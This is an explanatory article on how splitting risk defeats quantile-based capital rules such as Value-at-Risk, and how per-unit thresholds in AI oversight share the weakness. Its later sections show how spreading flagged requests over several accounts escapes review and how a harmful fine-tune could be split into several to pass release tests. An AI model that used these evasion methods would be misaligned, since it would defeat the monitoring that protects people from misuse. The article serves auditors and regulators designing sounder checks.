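# Splitting risk to escape a quantile-based rule, and how to measure the total risk of AI systems spread over many deployments

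## What a quantile rule measures and what it leaves out

Banks and insurers hold capital, money of their own beyond what they owe, so that losses in a bad year fall on the owners before they fall on depositors and policyholders. Regulators set the minimum amount, and since the 1990s they have usually based it on a quantile, which is the loss that a firm will exceed only rarely, such as in one year out of 200. Such a rule limits how often a firm may fail, but not how large the shortfall may be when it does. Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, proved that a firm can exploit this by dividing one business among enough subsidiaries. If the regulator adds up the subsidiaries' separate requirements, the total can fall to what the firm would need if its best possible outcome were certain.

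People who oversee AI systems face a similar problem. One AI model may serve millions of people through separate accounts, adapted copies and products, and a check on one of these does not necessarily cover the others. Whether the arithmetic of subsidiaries also applies to AI depends on what a quantile measures and what an AI check measures.

### Loss, quantile and Value-at-Risk

Write $L$ for the amount that a portfolio will have lost a year from now, with a profit counting as a negative loss. Nobody knows $L$ today, but past records or a model of the business give a probability to each value it might take. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that $L$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

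$$q_\alpha(L) = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Suppose portfolio A loses nothing with probability 95%, €1 million with probability 4.5% and €2 million with probability 0.5%. Its 99% quantile is €1 million, because the probability of losing at most that much is 99.5%, while the probability of losing nothing is only 95%. In finance, this quantile of the loss is called Value-at-Risk (VaR). Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, interprets it as the least capital an investor needs to stay solvent with probability $\alpha$, here 99%.

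Portfolio B has the same probabilities as A, but its worst outcome is a loss of €200 million instead of €2 million. Both have a 99% VaR of €1 million, although B's loss beyond that point is a hundred times as large. Raising the level to 99.5% changes neither VaR. Raising it to 99.6% would reveal the difference, but would still miss a disaster with a probability of 0.3% in another portfolio. Tasche lists among the main criticisms of VaR that it can be the same for a risk with a light tail (extreme losses very improbable) and a risk with a heavy one.

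Averaging several quantiles solves this problem only if the average extends to the worst outcomes. Weber groups together all the measures that give no weight to some worst share of outcomes, including "range value at risk", which averages the quantiles over a band that stops short of the extreme. For portfolios A and B, the average of all quantiles between 98% and 99.5% is again €1 million each, because it leaves out the worst 0.5% of outcomes.

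### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall (ES) has no such cut-off. It is the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 1%, and Tasche writes it as the average of every VaR from the level $\alpha$ upwards:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

The worst 1% of cases for portfolio A are the 0.5% in which it loses €2 million and another 0.5% in which it loses €1 million, so its 99% ES is €1.5 million. The same calculation gives €100.5 million for B.

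| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss (probability 0.5%) | €2 million | €200 million |
| 99% VaR | €1 million | €1 million |
| 99.5% VaR | €1 million | €1 million |
| 99% ES | €1.5 million | €100.5 million |
| 97.5% ES | €1.2 million | €40.8 million |

A simpler definition is common. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (Li, Zhang and He, 2026) defines ES as the mean of the outcome given that it is at or above the quantile. The paper assumes a continuous distribution, in which no single value has positive probability, and the two definitions then agree. They can differ when some loss values have positive probability. Portfolio A loses €1 million or more in 5% of cases, so the simpler formula averages over the worst 5% instead of the worst 1% and gives €1.1 million. Under the simpler definition, splitting a portfolio can also lower the total measured risk.

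### Subadditivity

A measure of risk $\rho$ is subadditive if it never gives the whole a higher figure than the sum of its parts:

$$\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2).$$

Splitting a portfolio cannot lower its total risk under a subadditive measure. ES is subadditive, but VaR is not. Suppose that each of two loans independently has a 0.9% chance of default, and that a default costs €10 million. Each loan has a 99% VaR of zero on its own, because the chance of default is below 1%. The chance of at least one default across the pair is about 1.8%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of €10 million. The 99% ES is €9 million for each loan alone, or €18 million in total, but only about €10.1 million for the pair.

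The effect remains when ordinary market noise is added to the rare event. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two independent assets whose returns follow a normal distribution, except that each has a 0.9% chance of an extra loss of 10. The 99% VaR is 3.1 for each asset and 9.8 for the two together, which is more than the sum of 6.2. Tasche gives an example with no jump, in which two independent risks have a 99% VaR of 98 each and about 203 together. He remarks that a measure of this sort might give a large firm a reason to split in two.

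These examples show that VaR can fail, not that it usually does. Tasche's two risks have tails so heavy that their average loss is infinite, and ES has no finite value for them either. Daníelsson and colleagues prove that for a wide class of heavy-tailed returns with a finite average, VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail. The main concern is a severe event whose probability is just below the level the rule examines. Daníelsson and colleagues identify credit risk, where a borrower either pays or defaults, as a typical source of such events.

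Subadditivity also helps someone who has risk figures for the parts but not for the whole. Tasche notes that the ES of the total is at most the sum of the parts' ES, however the parts depend on one another. The total reaches that limit when all the parts get worse together. VaR has no comparably easy limit, so an auditor who had every part's VaR would still have to find out how the parts depend on one another.

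### Capital requirements and the measures behind them

A capital requirement turns a measure of this kind into an obligation. Weber describes its main role as a buffer against losses that protects customers, policyholders and others with claims on the firm. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, the buffer has to be large enough that, in the directive's words, "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases". In symbols, if $E_1$ is the value of the insurer's assets minus its liabilities a year from now, the condition is

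$$P(E_1 < 0) \le 0.5\%,$$

and an insurer meets it exactly when its present net assets are at least the 99.5% VaR of the amount by which they might shrink. Suppose that an insurer has assets of €120 million and liabilities of €100 million. If the loss that it exceeds at most once in 200 years is €15 million, it passes with €5 million to spare. In the 200th year its policyholders may go short by €1 million or by €1 billion, and the requirement is the same.

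As Weber explains, the owners can pay themselves dividends only from what the firm has above the requirement, and limited liability spares them losses beyond the firm's capital. They therefore gain financially from a lower requirement and from a corporate structure that produces one.

VaR entered banking regulation in 1996, through an amendment to the first Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital. The amendment let banks use their own models to set capital against trading losses, at 99% over ten trading days. Solvency II later adopted 99.5% over a year. The Swiss Solvency Test, Switzerland's counterpart for insurers, uses ES at 99% instead. In 2016 the Basel standard for trading risk also switched to ES, at 97.5%. For normally distributed losses, 97.5% ES is almost the same as 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations against 2.33), so the requirement rises mainly for portfolios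 whose tails are heavier than normal.

Ten years on, the change is only partly in force. The Basel Committee, the body in which central banks and supervisors agree these standards, counted the revised market-risk rules as effective in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. Several of the largest markets were not among them:

- In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), issued with two other agencies in March, would replace the VaR-based measure with one based on ES. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December 2026.
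- The European Union is due to apply the new rules from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* sets out three years of relief, including a multiplier to offset increases in capital, subject to objection by the Parliament or the Council.
- The Bank of England plans to bring in the part on banks' own models on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest. During 2027, according to PwC, British banks may go on using their existing model permissions for eligible positions.

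Even where the new rules apply, a bank need not calculate its own ES and can instead choose a standardised approach, which uses formulas prescribed by the supervisor. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported that BMO and UBS, both under the new rules, had done so. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in November that risk managers expected few trading desks to return to internal models because of the latest reforms. Regulators have largely accepted the argument against VaR for trading risk, but few banks set capital using their own ES, and European insurers are still subject to a quantile-based rule.

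### Units and per-unit thresholds in AI

An AI model is a large file of numbers, and a company can run the same file for many users at once. A customer opens an account and sends requests under it. Some customers order a fine-tune, a copy of the model trained further on examples they supply, and this training can change how readily the copy refuses a harmful request. Businesses build a model or a fine-tune into a product, such as a booking assistant or a programming tool, with its own instructions and its own access to data and software. Each such installation is a deployment. The categories overlap, since one person may hold six accounts and one fine-tune may serve forty deployments. As with an insurer's subsidiaries, somebody may apply a rule to each of these separately, and the word "unit" will cover them all.

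A per-unit threshold is a level below which a unit attracts no charge, flag or review. In monitoring, the unit is often an account. Suppose a provider uses a classifier to mark suspicious requests, and sends any account with more than five marked requests in a day to human reviewers. An account with five is treated the same as an account with none. If ten thousand accounts each have five, the reviewers see none of that day's 50,000 marked requests.

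Testing before release usually evaluates a single version of a model or a fine-tune. Testers run it on a fixed set of tasks and call for further safeguards only if it shows too much dangerous skill or gives harmful answers too often. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer in 10,000, and a model passes with a true rate exactly at the limit. If each deployment handles 100,000 requests a day, one deployment will give about ten harmful answers daily, and a thousand will give about 10,000. The test result is the same in both cases because the test doesn't measure the number of deployments.

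Neither of these thresholds is a quantile of a loss. A quantile rule leaves out how bad things get beyond a rare event, the account rule leaves out anything below a fixed amount, and the release test leaves out the scale of use. Weber's theorem therefore does not automatically apply to them, and an AI developer with a thousand deployments may have no wish to evade a rule. But all of these rules assess one unit at a time, and somebody has to answer for the model as a whole. This leaves open whether the total risk has any limit when every unit passes.

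## Testing whether splitting lowers a capital requirement

Tasche remarked in 2002 that VaR might give a large firm a reason to split in two, but he left open how much the firm could save. In *The VaR at Risk*, a note first drafted in 2008, Galichon (2021) proved that for any loss with an upper limit and any VaR level, some division of the firm reduces its required capital to zero.

### Galichon's construction

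Galichon imagines a trading floor whose total loss $L$ lies somewhere between zero and a known maximum. The managers can organise the floor into as many desks as they like, and they decide what each desk is liable for. Each desk has to hold capital equal to its own VaR, and the managers want the sum to be as small as possible:

$$\min_{N,\;L_1,\dots,L_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i=L,\qquad \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L_i)\ge 0.$$

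The desks' losses must add up to $L$ in every outcome, so no risk leaves the firm. No desk may report a negative VaR, because that could offset another desk's requirement. The mathematics is the same if the desks are subsidiaries.

The solution is to cut the range of possible losses into bands, each narrow enough that the chance of the loss landing in it is below the cut-off (1% for a 99% VaR). Each subsidiary is assigned one band and is liable for the entire loss if it lands there, and for nothing otherwise. Suppose a firm has a 4% chance of a loss, which is equally likely to be any amount up to €40 million. The 99% VaR is €30 million, because the chance of a larger loss is 1%. The managers set up five subsidiaries. The first pays if the loss is below €8 million, the second if it is between €8 million and €16 million, and so on up to €40 million. A loss of €20 million would fall entirely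 on the third. Each subsidiary has only a 0.8% chance of losing anything, so every VaR is zero and the firm needs no capital.

Dividing the same loss into layers would not lower the capital requirement. With layers, one subsidiary pays the first €8 million of any loss, the next pays the second €8 million, and so on, so several of them lose money in a bad year. Their VaRs are €8 million, €8 million, €8 million, €6 million and zero, which add up to the original €30 million. Galichon's bands lower the requirement because no two subsidiaries ever lose money in the same year.

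Slicing fails if a single loss amount is more likely than the cut-off, because even the narrowest band around it is then too probable. For such cases Galichon uses a lottery in which the parent company draws one of its $N$ subsidiaries at random when the loss occurs, and that subsidiary pays all of it, so the parent is always covered. With more than 100 subsidiaries, each has less than a 1% chance of having to pay, even if the firm is certain to make a loss. If a loss is unlikely, far fewer subsidiaries are enough.

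### Five subsidiaries

Take a firm that faces one possible loss of €100 million, with a probability of 4%. Its 99% VaR is €100 million, because the chance of losing nothing is only 96%. The firm sets up five subsidiaries and draws one of them to pay if the loss occurs. Each is then liable with a probability of 0.8%, so each has a VaR of zero, and so has the group. (Four subsidiaries at exactly 1% each would just pass as well.)

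Under 99% ES, the undivided firm also needs €100 million, since it loses that amount in all of its worst 1% of cases. Each subsidiary loses €100 million in only 0.8% of all cases, so the other 0.2% in its worst 1% are cases with no loss, and its average loss across that 1% is €80 million. The five together need €400 million.

| € million | Undivided firm | Each subsidiary | Five subsidiaries together |
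|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% ES | 100 | 80 | 400 |
| 97.5% ES | 100 | 32 | 160 |

The split leaves people with claims on the firm much worse off, although the VaR rule is satisfied throughout. Before the split, the firm held €100 million and could always pay in full. Afterwards, each subsidiary fails less than once in a hundred years, as the rule requires, but about once in 25 years one of them fails, owing €100 million and having nothing to pay it with. Under ES, the firm has no reason to split, because splitting would quadruple the capital it needs.

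### How far the total can fall

Galichon left open what the lowest total would be if the firm could create only a fixed number of subsidiaries. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, supply the answer. Call the probability that a rule disregards its tail, so that a 99% VaR has a tail of 1%, and let $t_i$ be the tail allowed to entity $i$. Then, as long as the tails add up to less than 100%,

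$$\min_{L_1+\dots+L_n=L}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{VaR}_{1-t_i}(L_i)\;=\;\mathrm{VaR}_{1-(t_1+\dots+t_n)}(L).$$

In words, $n$ entities with a 1% tail each can bring the total down to the VaR of the whole at an $n$% tail.

No division can do better. Each entity loses more than its own VaR with probability at most $t_i$, so the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the tails. Otherwise, every entity stays within its VaR, and the total loss is at most the sum of the VaRs. That sum therefore can't be lower than the VaR of the whole at the combined tail.

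If the loss is never negative, ranking the outcomes from worst to best gives a split that reaches this minimum. The first entity bears the whole loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, the second bears it in the next 1%, and so on. The last entity bears it in all the remaining outcomes and is the only one that needs any capital.

How quickly the total falls depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose a firm always loses at least €10 million, and the chance of losing more than €$x$ million is $(10/x)^2$. Large losses are then fairly common, and the undivided firm has a 99% VaR of €100 million.

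| Entities with a 1% tail each | Combined tail | Lowest possible total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 4 | 4% | 50 |
| 25 | 25% | 20 |
| 100 | 100% | 10 |

In the last row, the capital requirement falls to the best case, as Weber proved it can. The entities may be under different rules, but each rule must disregard some worst share of outcomes (its tail), and the tails must add up to at least 100%. Under Solvency II, each tail is 0.5%, so it would take 200 entities.

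Embrechts and colleagues give a formula for range value at risk that explains why splitting a risk does not lower ES. When several entities divide a risk, the fractions of worst outcomes that their rules ignore add up, and the band over which the combined rule averages is as wide as the widest band among them. ES ignores none of the worst outcomes, so the sum stays at zero however many entities there are. In the example above, the undivided firm has a 99% ES of €200 million, and dividing the risk among entities under the same rule cannot lower the total.

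These formulas assume that everybody knows the probabilities. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) extends them to quantiles that do not require a single agreed probability for each event. Sharing a risk then produces either another quantile of the same kind or a total with no lower limit.

### Wang's measure of regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage is an arrangement that lowers a firm's requirement without lowering its risk. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, measures how much of it a rule $\rho$ permits. He takes the requirement for the undivided risk and subtracts the least total that any division into any number of parts can reach or approach:

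$$\Phi_\rho(L)=\rho(L)-\inf\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho(L_i)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ L_1+\dots+L_n=L\Big\}.$$

A rule is free of regulatory arbitrage if this difference is zero for every risk, which happens exactly when the rule is subadditive. Wang calls the arbitrage limited if the difference is always finite, unlimited if it is infinite for some risks, and infinite if it is infinite for all of them. VaR has infinite arbitrage at every level.

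The score is infinite because Wang allows negative capital requirements. Galichon rules them out, which is why the firm with five subsidiaries saved only €100 million. Suppose that a firm divides all possible outcomes into 100 groups with a probability of 1% each, and assigns one group to each of 100 subsidiaries. Each of the first 99 subsidiaries promises to pay the hundredth €1 billion if an outcome in its own group occurs. None of the 99 needs capital for this promise, because each has only a 1% chance of having to pay. The hundredth receives €1 billion in 99% of outcomes, so its VaR is minus €1 billion. If each subsidiary also bears the firm's original loss in its own group of outcomes, the firm's total requirement is minus €1 billion. The promises cancel out within the firm and don't change its real risk. They can be of any size, so the total requirement has no lower limit.

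Weber doubts that insurers could make such promises in practice if there were a limit on how much each subsidiary could owe, so the infinite score is mostly a mathematical result. The fall to zero, or to the best case, needs no such promises and is the more serious problem for a regulator.

Limited arbitrage can still be large. The exponential measure, for example, is

$$\rho(L)=\frac{1}{a}\ln \mathrm{E}\big(e^{aL}\big),$$

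where E stands for the average and a larger $a$ gives more weight to large losses. With $a=0.05$ and amounts in millions, a 4% chance of losing €100 million requires €38.6 million. If five subsidiaries each take a fifth of any loss, each needs €1.3 million and the five need €6.6 million together. As the slices become finer, the total approaches €4 million, which is the average loss. Tsanakas (2009), in *To split or not to split*, explains that measures of this type charge more per euro as a position grows. They are convex, meaning that a mixture of two positions never has a higher figure than the corresponding average of their separate figures, but they do not rise in simple proportion to size. He shows that they give a firm an incentive to keep splitting without end.

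Wang's score measures only what a firm can gain by splitting under a single rule. Righi and Moresco (2020), in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, extend the idea to fragments that face different rules, as subsidiaries in different countries might. A rule that scores zero can still be weakened in other ways. *Mean-$\rho$ portfolio selection and $\rho$-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) describes markets where returns are so high relative to risk that a limit on measured risk no longer restrains an investor, even without splitting.

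### The transfers that a firm would need

All of these results depend on the firm being able to divide its total loss among its subsidiaries in any way it likes, which Weber assumes it can do through legally binding contracts. This is a strong assumption, because most ordinary ways of dividing a business would not lower the capital requirement. If each of the five subsidiaries took a fixed fifth of the €100 million loss, each would lose €20 million with a probability of 4%. Each would then have a VaR of €20 million, and the group would still need €100 million.

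Wang and Wei (2020), in *Characterizing optimal allocations in quantile-based risk sharing*, find that mutually exclusive losses, where only one entity loses at a time, play an important part in the best divisions. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) adds that with three or more entities under quantile rules, a division in which all the parts get worse together is never among the best. Fixed percentage shares do not lower the total requirement under VaR, but an auditor has reason to look closely at a contract that sends the whole loss to a different company depending on the size of the loss or on a random draw.

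It is unclear how closely a real firm could follow the theory. Galichon points out that managers could approximate his bands with combinations of standard options, which are contracts that pay out when a price ends above or below a set level. That works for losses that follow market prices, but less obviously for other losses, such as those from a lawsuit. Weber leaves for later research how to build the transfers from traded securities, or at least from quantities that managers can't easily manipulate. Neither offers evidence that firms have split risk this way on purpose, and Galichon calls his example far too stylised to be a model of the credit market in 2007 and 2008.

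The firm also has to know its probabilities well. If the true chance of the €100 million loss is 5.5% instead of 4%, each of the five subsidiaries is liable with a probability of 1.1%. Each subsidiary's VaR is then €100 million instead of zero, and the group needs €500 million, five times what the undivided firm would have needed. Embrechts and colleagues prove more generally that, for continuously distributed losses, no best division is robust if even one entity's risk is measured by VaR, because a small error in the assumed distribution can change the total by a large amount. They also prove that a robust best division exists if every entity's risk is measured by ES. A firm can protect itself by creating more subsidiaries than it needs. With ten, each would be liable with a probability of 0.4%, and the true chance of the loss would have to exceed 10% before any of them needed capital.

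If a regulator could identify every member of the group and measured them as a single firm, instead of adding up their separate requirements, it would again arrive at €100 million.

### What costs change

Each subsidiary needs directors, accounts and a licence, but the results so far ignore these costs. Galichon suggested adding a cost that rises with the number of desks, which could also represent a regulator's penalty on complexity, but he did not solve the problem with this cost included. Tsanakas also relies on costs to keep splitting from continuing indefinitely. *Risk sharing for capital requirements with multidimensional security markets* (2018) proves that if the cost grows without limit as the number of subsidiaries increases, some finite number of them is best. The proof is for convex risk measures and does not cover VaR.

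The formula of Embrechts and colleagues makes the VaR calculation simple as long as no subsidiary reports a negative requirement. The earlier firm that always loses at least €10 million needs €$100/\sqrt{n}$ million in capital if it has $n$ subsidiaries. If holding capital costs 10% of the amount per year, the undivided firm pays €10 million a year.

| Yearly cost of each subsidiary | Best number | Capital required (€ million) |
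|---|---|---|
| €3 million | 1 | 100 |
| €500,000 | 5 | 45 |
| €50,000 | 22 | 21 |

How far the firm splits therefore depends on the cost of each subsidiary. Only a cost above about €2.9 million per subsidiary would keep it from splitting, and at €500,000 it would still cut its capital requirement by more than half.

When only one loss is possible, splitting saves nothing until there are enough subsidiaries to remove the whole requirement. The firm with a 4% chance of losing €100 million needs four; two or three save nothing. If capital again costs 10% a year, the firm saves €10 million a year by adding three companies, so each would have to cost more than €3.3 million a year to make the split unprofitable. With a possible loss of €1 billion, that figure rises to €33 million. A fixed cost per subsidiary therefore deters small firms more than large ones, although a large firm's failure would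 usually do more damage.

If a firm can use promises like those in the example with 100 subsidiaries, the cost of running the subsidiaries does not prevent splitting, because that cost is finite and the promises can reduce the measured total by any amount.

### Reaching the same division without a parent company

Embrechts and colleagues also study the case where no parent company designs the division and independent firms each consider only their own requirement. In their model, every firm starts with some risk and can pay others to take over parts of it. Each firm must end up with between none and all of the total risk. They look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of prices at which no firm can do better by changing its choice and the firms together hold exactly the total risk.

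If all the firms are under VaR and the probability of any loss is at most the sum of their tails, the division a parent company would have chosen is such an equilibrium. Five unrelated firms with 1% tails meet this condition when the probability of loss is 4%. The equilibrium price is zero because each firm can accept a 0.8% chance of owing €100 million without changing its capital requirement, which is all it cares about in this version of the model.

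In a more realistic version, each firm minimises its average loss plus the cost of its capital. The same division is still an equilibrium under a similar condition, but a firm now charges the average loss on the part it takes over, which is €0.8 million for each of the five. The firm that started with the risk could pass all of it on for €4 million, and none of the five firms taking a part would need capital for it.

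If a loss is more likely than the combined tails allow for, Embrechts and colleagues do not know whether an equilibrium exists. Their result also assumes that the firms agree on the probabilities. A later paper, *Quantile-based risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs* (Embrechts, Liu and colleagues, 2018), finds that firms under VaR have no competitive equilibrium when their beliefs differ, and banks and insurers often use their own models. They may still reduce their capital through private deals, but the theory no longer predicts that a market will settle on the best division.

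Even so, the market version matters for supervision, because the regulator has no group to measure as one firm. Embrechts and colleagues suggest reading their formula as a worst case, meaning the least total capital that a system of firms might hold. Thirty firms with a 1% tail each have a combined tail of 30%, so their regulator can count only on enough total capital to cover the loss that the whole system exceeds in three years out of ten. They also conclude that regulators who use VaR have to limit how far a single firm may fragment itself.

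### A short test for any rule

An auditor does not need a theorem to show that a rule has this weakness, since a single division that lowers the total is enough. There are two basic ways to divide a risk. Splitting by probability gives each unit the full loss, but too rarely for the rule to register it, as with the five subsidiaries. Splitting by size gives each unit a piece too small for the rule to register, or at least to charge for in full. The test tries both:

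1. Choose a loss that the rule clearly charges for, and write down the charge for the undivided firm.
2. Split the loss by probability. Each of $N$ units bears all of it in one $N$th of the cases in which it occurs. Add up the charges, and increase $N$ until each unit's chance of a loss is well below any cut-off in the rule.
3. Split the loss by size. Each of $N$ units bears one $N$th of it whenever it occurs. Add up the charges for several values of $N$.
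4. If any total is lower than the original charge, compare the saving with the cost of running the extra units, and find out whether anyone could arrange such a division.

In the example of the €100 million loss, VaR would pass the test with two or three units, so the test should include more. The results with five units follow.

| € million | Undivided | Split by probability | Split by size |
|---|---|---|---|
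| 99% VaR | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 99% ES | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Exponential measure ($a=0.05$) | 38.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |

VaR fails only when the firm splits the loss by probability, and the exponential measure fails only when the firm splits the loss by size, so an auditor who tried only one kind of split would wrongly approve one of the two rules. A single failure proves that splitting can lower the requirement. A measure that passes may still fail on a loss or division that the auditor didn't try, and ruling that out requires a proof that the measure is subadditive, which exists for ES.

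## Finding out which kind of splitting an AI threshold is open to

The test for capital rules covered two ways of dividing a risk, by probability and by size. AI thresholds can fail in the same two ways, depending on whether they limit how often something happens or how much of it there is. They can also fail through accumulation, where the total risk grows because more units pass, even if nobody splits anything to escape the rule.

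### Fine-tunes, accounts and deployments

Splitting by probability can get around a limit on a rate, such as the share of test tasks on which a fine-tune may give a harmful answer. Suppose testers reject any fine-tune that gives harmful answers on more than 1% of tasks, and one fine-tune does so on 4%. If its maker replaced it with five, each harmful on a different 0.8% of tasks, all five would pass, but someone with access to all of them could still get a harmful answer on the full 4%. The arithmetic and the requirements are the same as for the firm with five subsidiaries. The harmful cases must not overlap, and the maker has to know the rates well. These requirements are probably harder to meet through training than through a contract, so an evader would usually look for an easier way.

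Splitting by size works against a limit on an amount, and it is the main weakness of rules applied to individual accounts. Suppose a provider gives points to suspicious requests and reviews any account that collects more than 10 points in a month. A user whose requests earn 30 points in one account that month will face a review. If the user spreads the requests evenly over four accounts, each account collects 7.5 points and the provider reviews none of them. The user doesn't need to know any probabilities or have a contract that decides which account bears which outcome.

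Some rules for fine-tunes also limit an amount. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model takes on legal duties as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Three successive modifications at 30% would each stay below the threshold, although together they would use 90%. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission might still treat such a series as a single modification. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tunes fall below the threshold, so a model can have a very large number of modified copies whose makers have none of these duties.

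Accumulation is mainly a problem of deployments. Suppose that a provider approves any deployment whose chance of a severe failure is at most 0.1% a year, and that 1,000 deployments pass with a chance of exactly 0.1%. If they fail independently of one another, the chance of at least one severe failure in a year is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the same formula to a single AI agent, a system that takes actions such as making payments or editing records. Each step has a small chance of causing harm, so the risk grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone reviews its work. Every deployment passes honestly, and businesses have ordinary commercial reasons to open them, so a search for suspicious behaviour would find nothing.

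Legal definitions can leave the same gap. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most capable AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If 30 separate incidents each seriously injured 40 people, 1,200 people would be injured in total, but no incident would reach the threshold.

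### When splitting can lower a charge

A capital requirement, a staff review and a legal duty are all charges in a broad sense. In these examples, each unit's charge is calculated separately and is zero below some level, and the total is the sum of the charges.

Weber considers a large family of risk measures for setting capital. Under these measures, the capital for a single possible loss is the size of the loss multiplied by a function $g(p)$ of its probability $p$. For 99% VaR, $g$ is 0 when $p$ is at most 1%, and 1 above that. For 99% ES, $g$ rises in a straight line from 0 at $p=0$ to 1 at $p=1\%$, and stays there. Weber's theorem needs $g$ to stay at zero over a range of probabilities, a condition he builds into his definition. VaR meets this condition, but ES does not.

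The same reasoning works for other amounts. Let $f(x)$ be the charge for a unit with amount $x$, which might be a probability, a number of points or a quantity of computing power. Assume that $f(0)=0$, so that an idle unit costs nothing. As with measures of risk, splitting can never lower the total charge if $f$ is subadditive, so that for all amounts $x$ and $y$

$$f(x+y)\le f(x)+f(y).$$

Applying the inequality repeatedly covers a split into any number of parts:

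$$f(x_1+\dots+x_n)\le f(x_1)+f(x_2+\dots+x_n)\le\dots\le f(x_1)+\dots+f(x_n).$$

If the inequality fails for even one pair, a unit with amount $x+y$ can lower its charge by dividing into $x$ and $y$.

A rule with a free allowance always breaks the condition, unless it never charges anybody. Suppose that $f$ is zero up to some threshold $t$ and positive for a larger amount $z$. Splitting $z$ into $\lceil z/t \rceil$ equal pieces makes each piece no larger than $t$, so the total charge is zero.

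A rule without a free allowance can also fail if the charge rises faster than the amount. The table applies five possible charges to the user with 30 points.

| Charge for each account | One account with 30 points | Four accounts with 7.5 points each |
|---|---|---|
| One review above 10 points | 1 | 0 |
| Points in excess of 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Square of the points | 900 | 225 |
| The points themselves | 30 | 30 |
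| Square root of the points | 5.5 | 11.0 |

Only the last two meet the condition. A provider could apply the proportional charge by choosing accounts for review at random, with a 1% chance for every point. The expected number of reviews is then 0.3 whether the user has one account or four, and the chance of at least one review falls only slightly, from 30% to 27%. But the provider would also have to review harmless accounts. If a million of them collected half a point each on average, the provider would review about 5,000 a month. A threshold avoids those reviews, which is a good reason to have one, but it also creates the free allowance.

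When risk accumulates across deployments, a better measure helps only if somebody adds up the results. Suppose each severe failure among the 1,000 deployments costs €1 million. The 99% VaR of every deployment is zero, and so is the sum. The 99% ES is €100,000 each, or €100 million in total. If the deployments fail independently, their combined 99% ES is only about €4.4 million, so the sum greatly overstates the risk, which is the safer error. If they all failed at once, the combined ES would be €100 million. A provider that only compared each deployment's €100,000 with a limit would learn nothing about the total from ES.

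### Harm that arises only in combination

The condition on $f$ assumes that the total is the sum of the amounts. This is always true of subsidiaries' losses, but it need not be true of harm from AI accounts or deployments. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, allows the total outcome of a process that uses AI to be either the sum of the outcomes at each stage or a more general function of them. Misuse often requires the more general function. Someone might use four accounts to ask four questions, each of which thousands of students also ask, and combine the answers to do something that no single answer would allow.

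Subadditivity gives no protection here. Each account, taken by itself, causes no harm with certainty, so its ES is zero, and four zeros add up to zero however bad the combined result is. Any other measure that gives zero to a harmless account has the same problem. A provider that replaced a quantile with ES for each account would therefore not have repaired its rule. ES still satisfies the inequality, but the inequality limits the risk of the sum of the separate harms, and the harm here is not that sum. Write $I$ for the extra harm that comes from combining two units. Then

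$$\mathrm{ES}(L_1+L_2+I)\le \mathrm{ES}(L_1)+\mathrm{ES}(L_2)+\mathrm{ES}(I),$$

and only somebody who examines the units together can estimate the last term.

Bank regulation has run into the same difficulty. Banks calculated capital for market risk (changes in prices and exchange rates) and credit risk (borrowers who do not repay) separately and added the two. In *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008) proved that a subadditive measure guarantees that this sum is cautious only if the portfolio separates into one part that depends only on market risk and another that depends only on credit risk. Many people had thought the sum was always cautious, because a diversified whole should be no riskier than its parts. In the paper's simplest example, the loss is the product of two factors that both start at 0.5. Raising either factor to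 5.5 adds 2.5 to the loss, but raising both adds 30.

They then simulated a portfolio of 100 loans in Swiss francs to borrowers whose income was in euros. They calculated credit risk with exchange rates and the wider economy held at their expected values, and market risk on the assumption that nobody would default. Both calculations therefore left out the main danger, a rise in the franc that leaves borrowers unable to repay. For borrowers with good credit ratings, the capital needed for the two risks together was between 1.13 and 8.22 times the sum of the separate figures, depending on how far into the tail the calculation went. Breuer and colleagues used ES throughout to rule out a lack of subadditivity in the measure as the cause of the gap.

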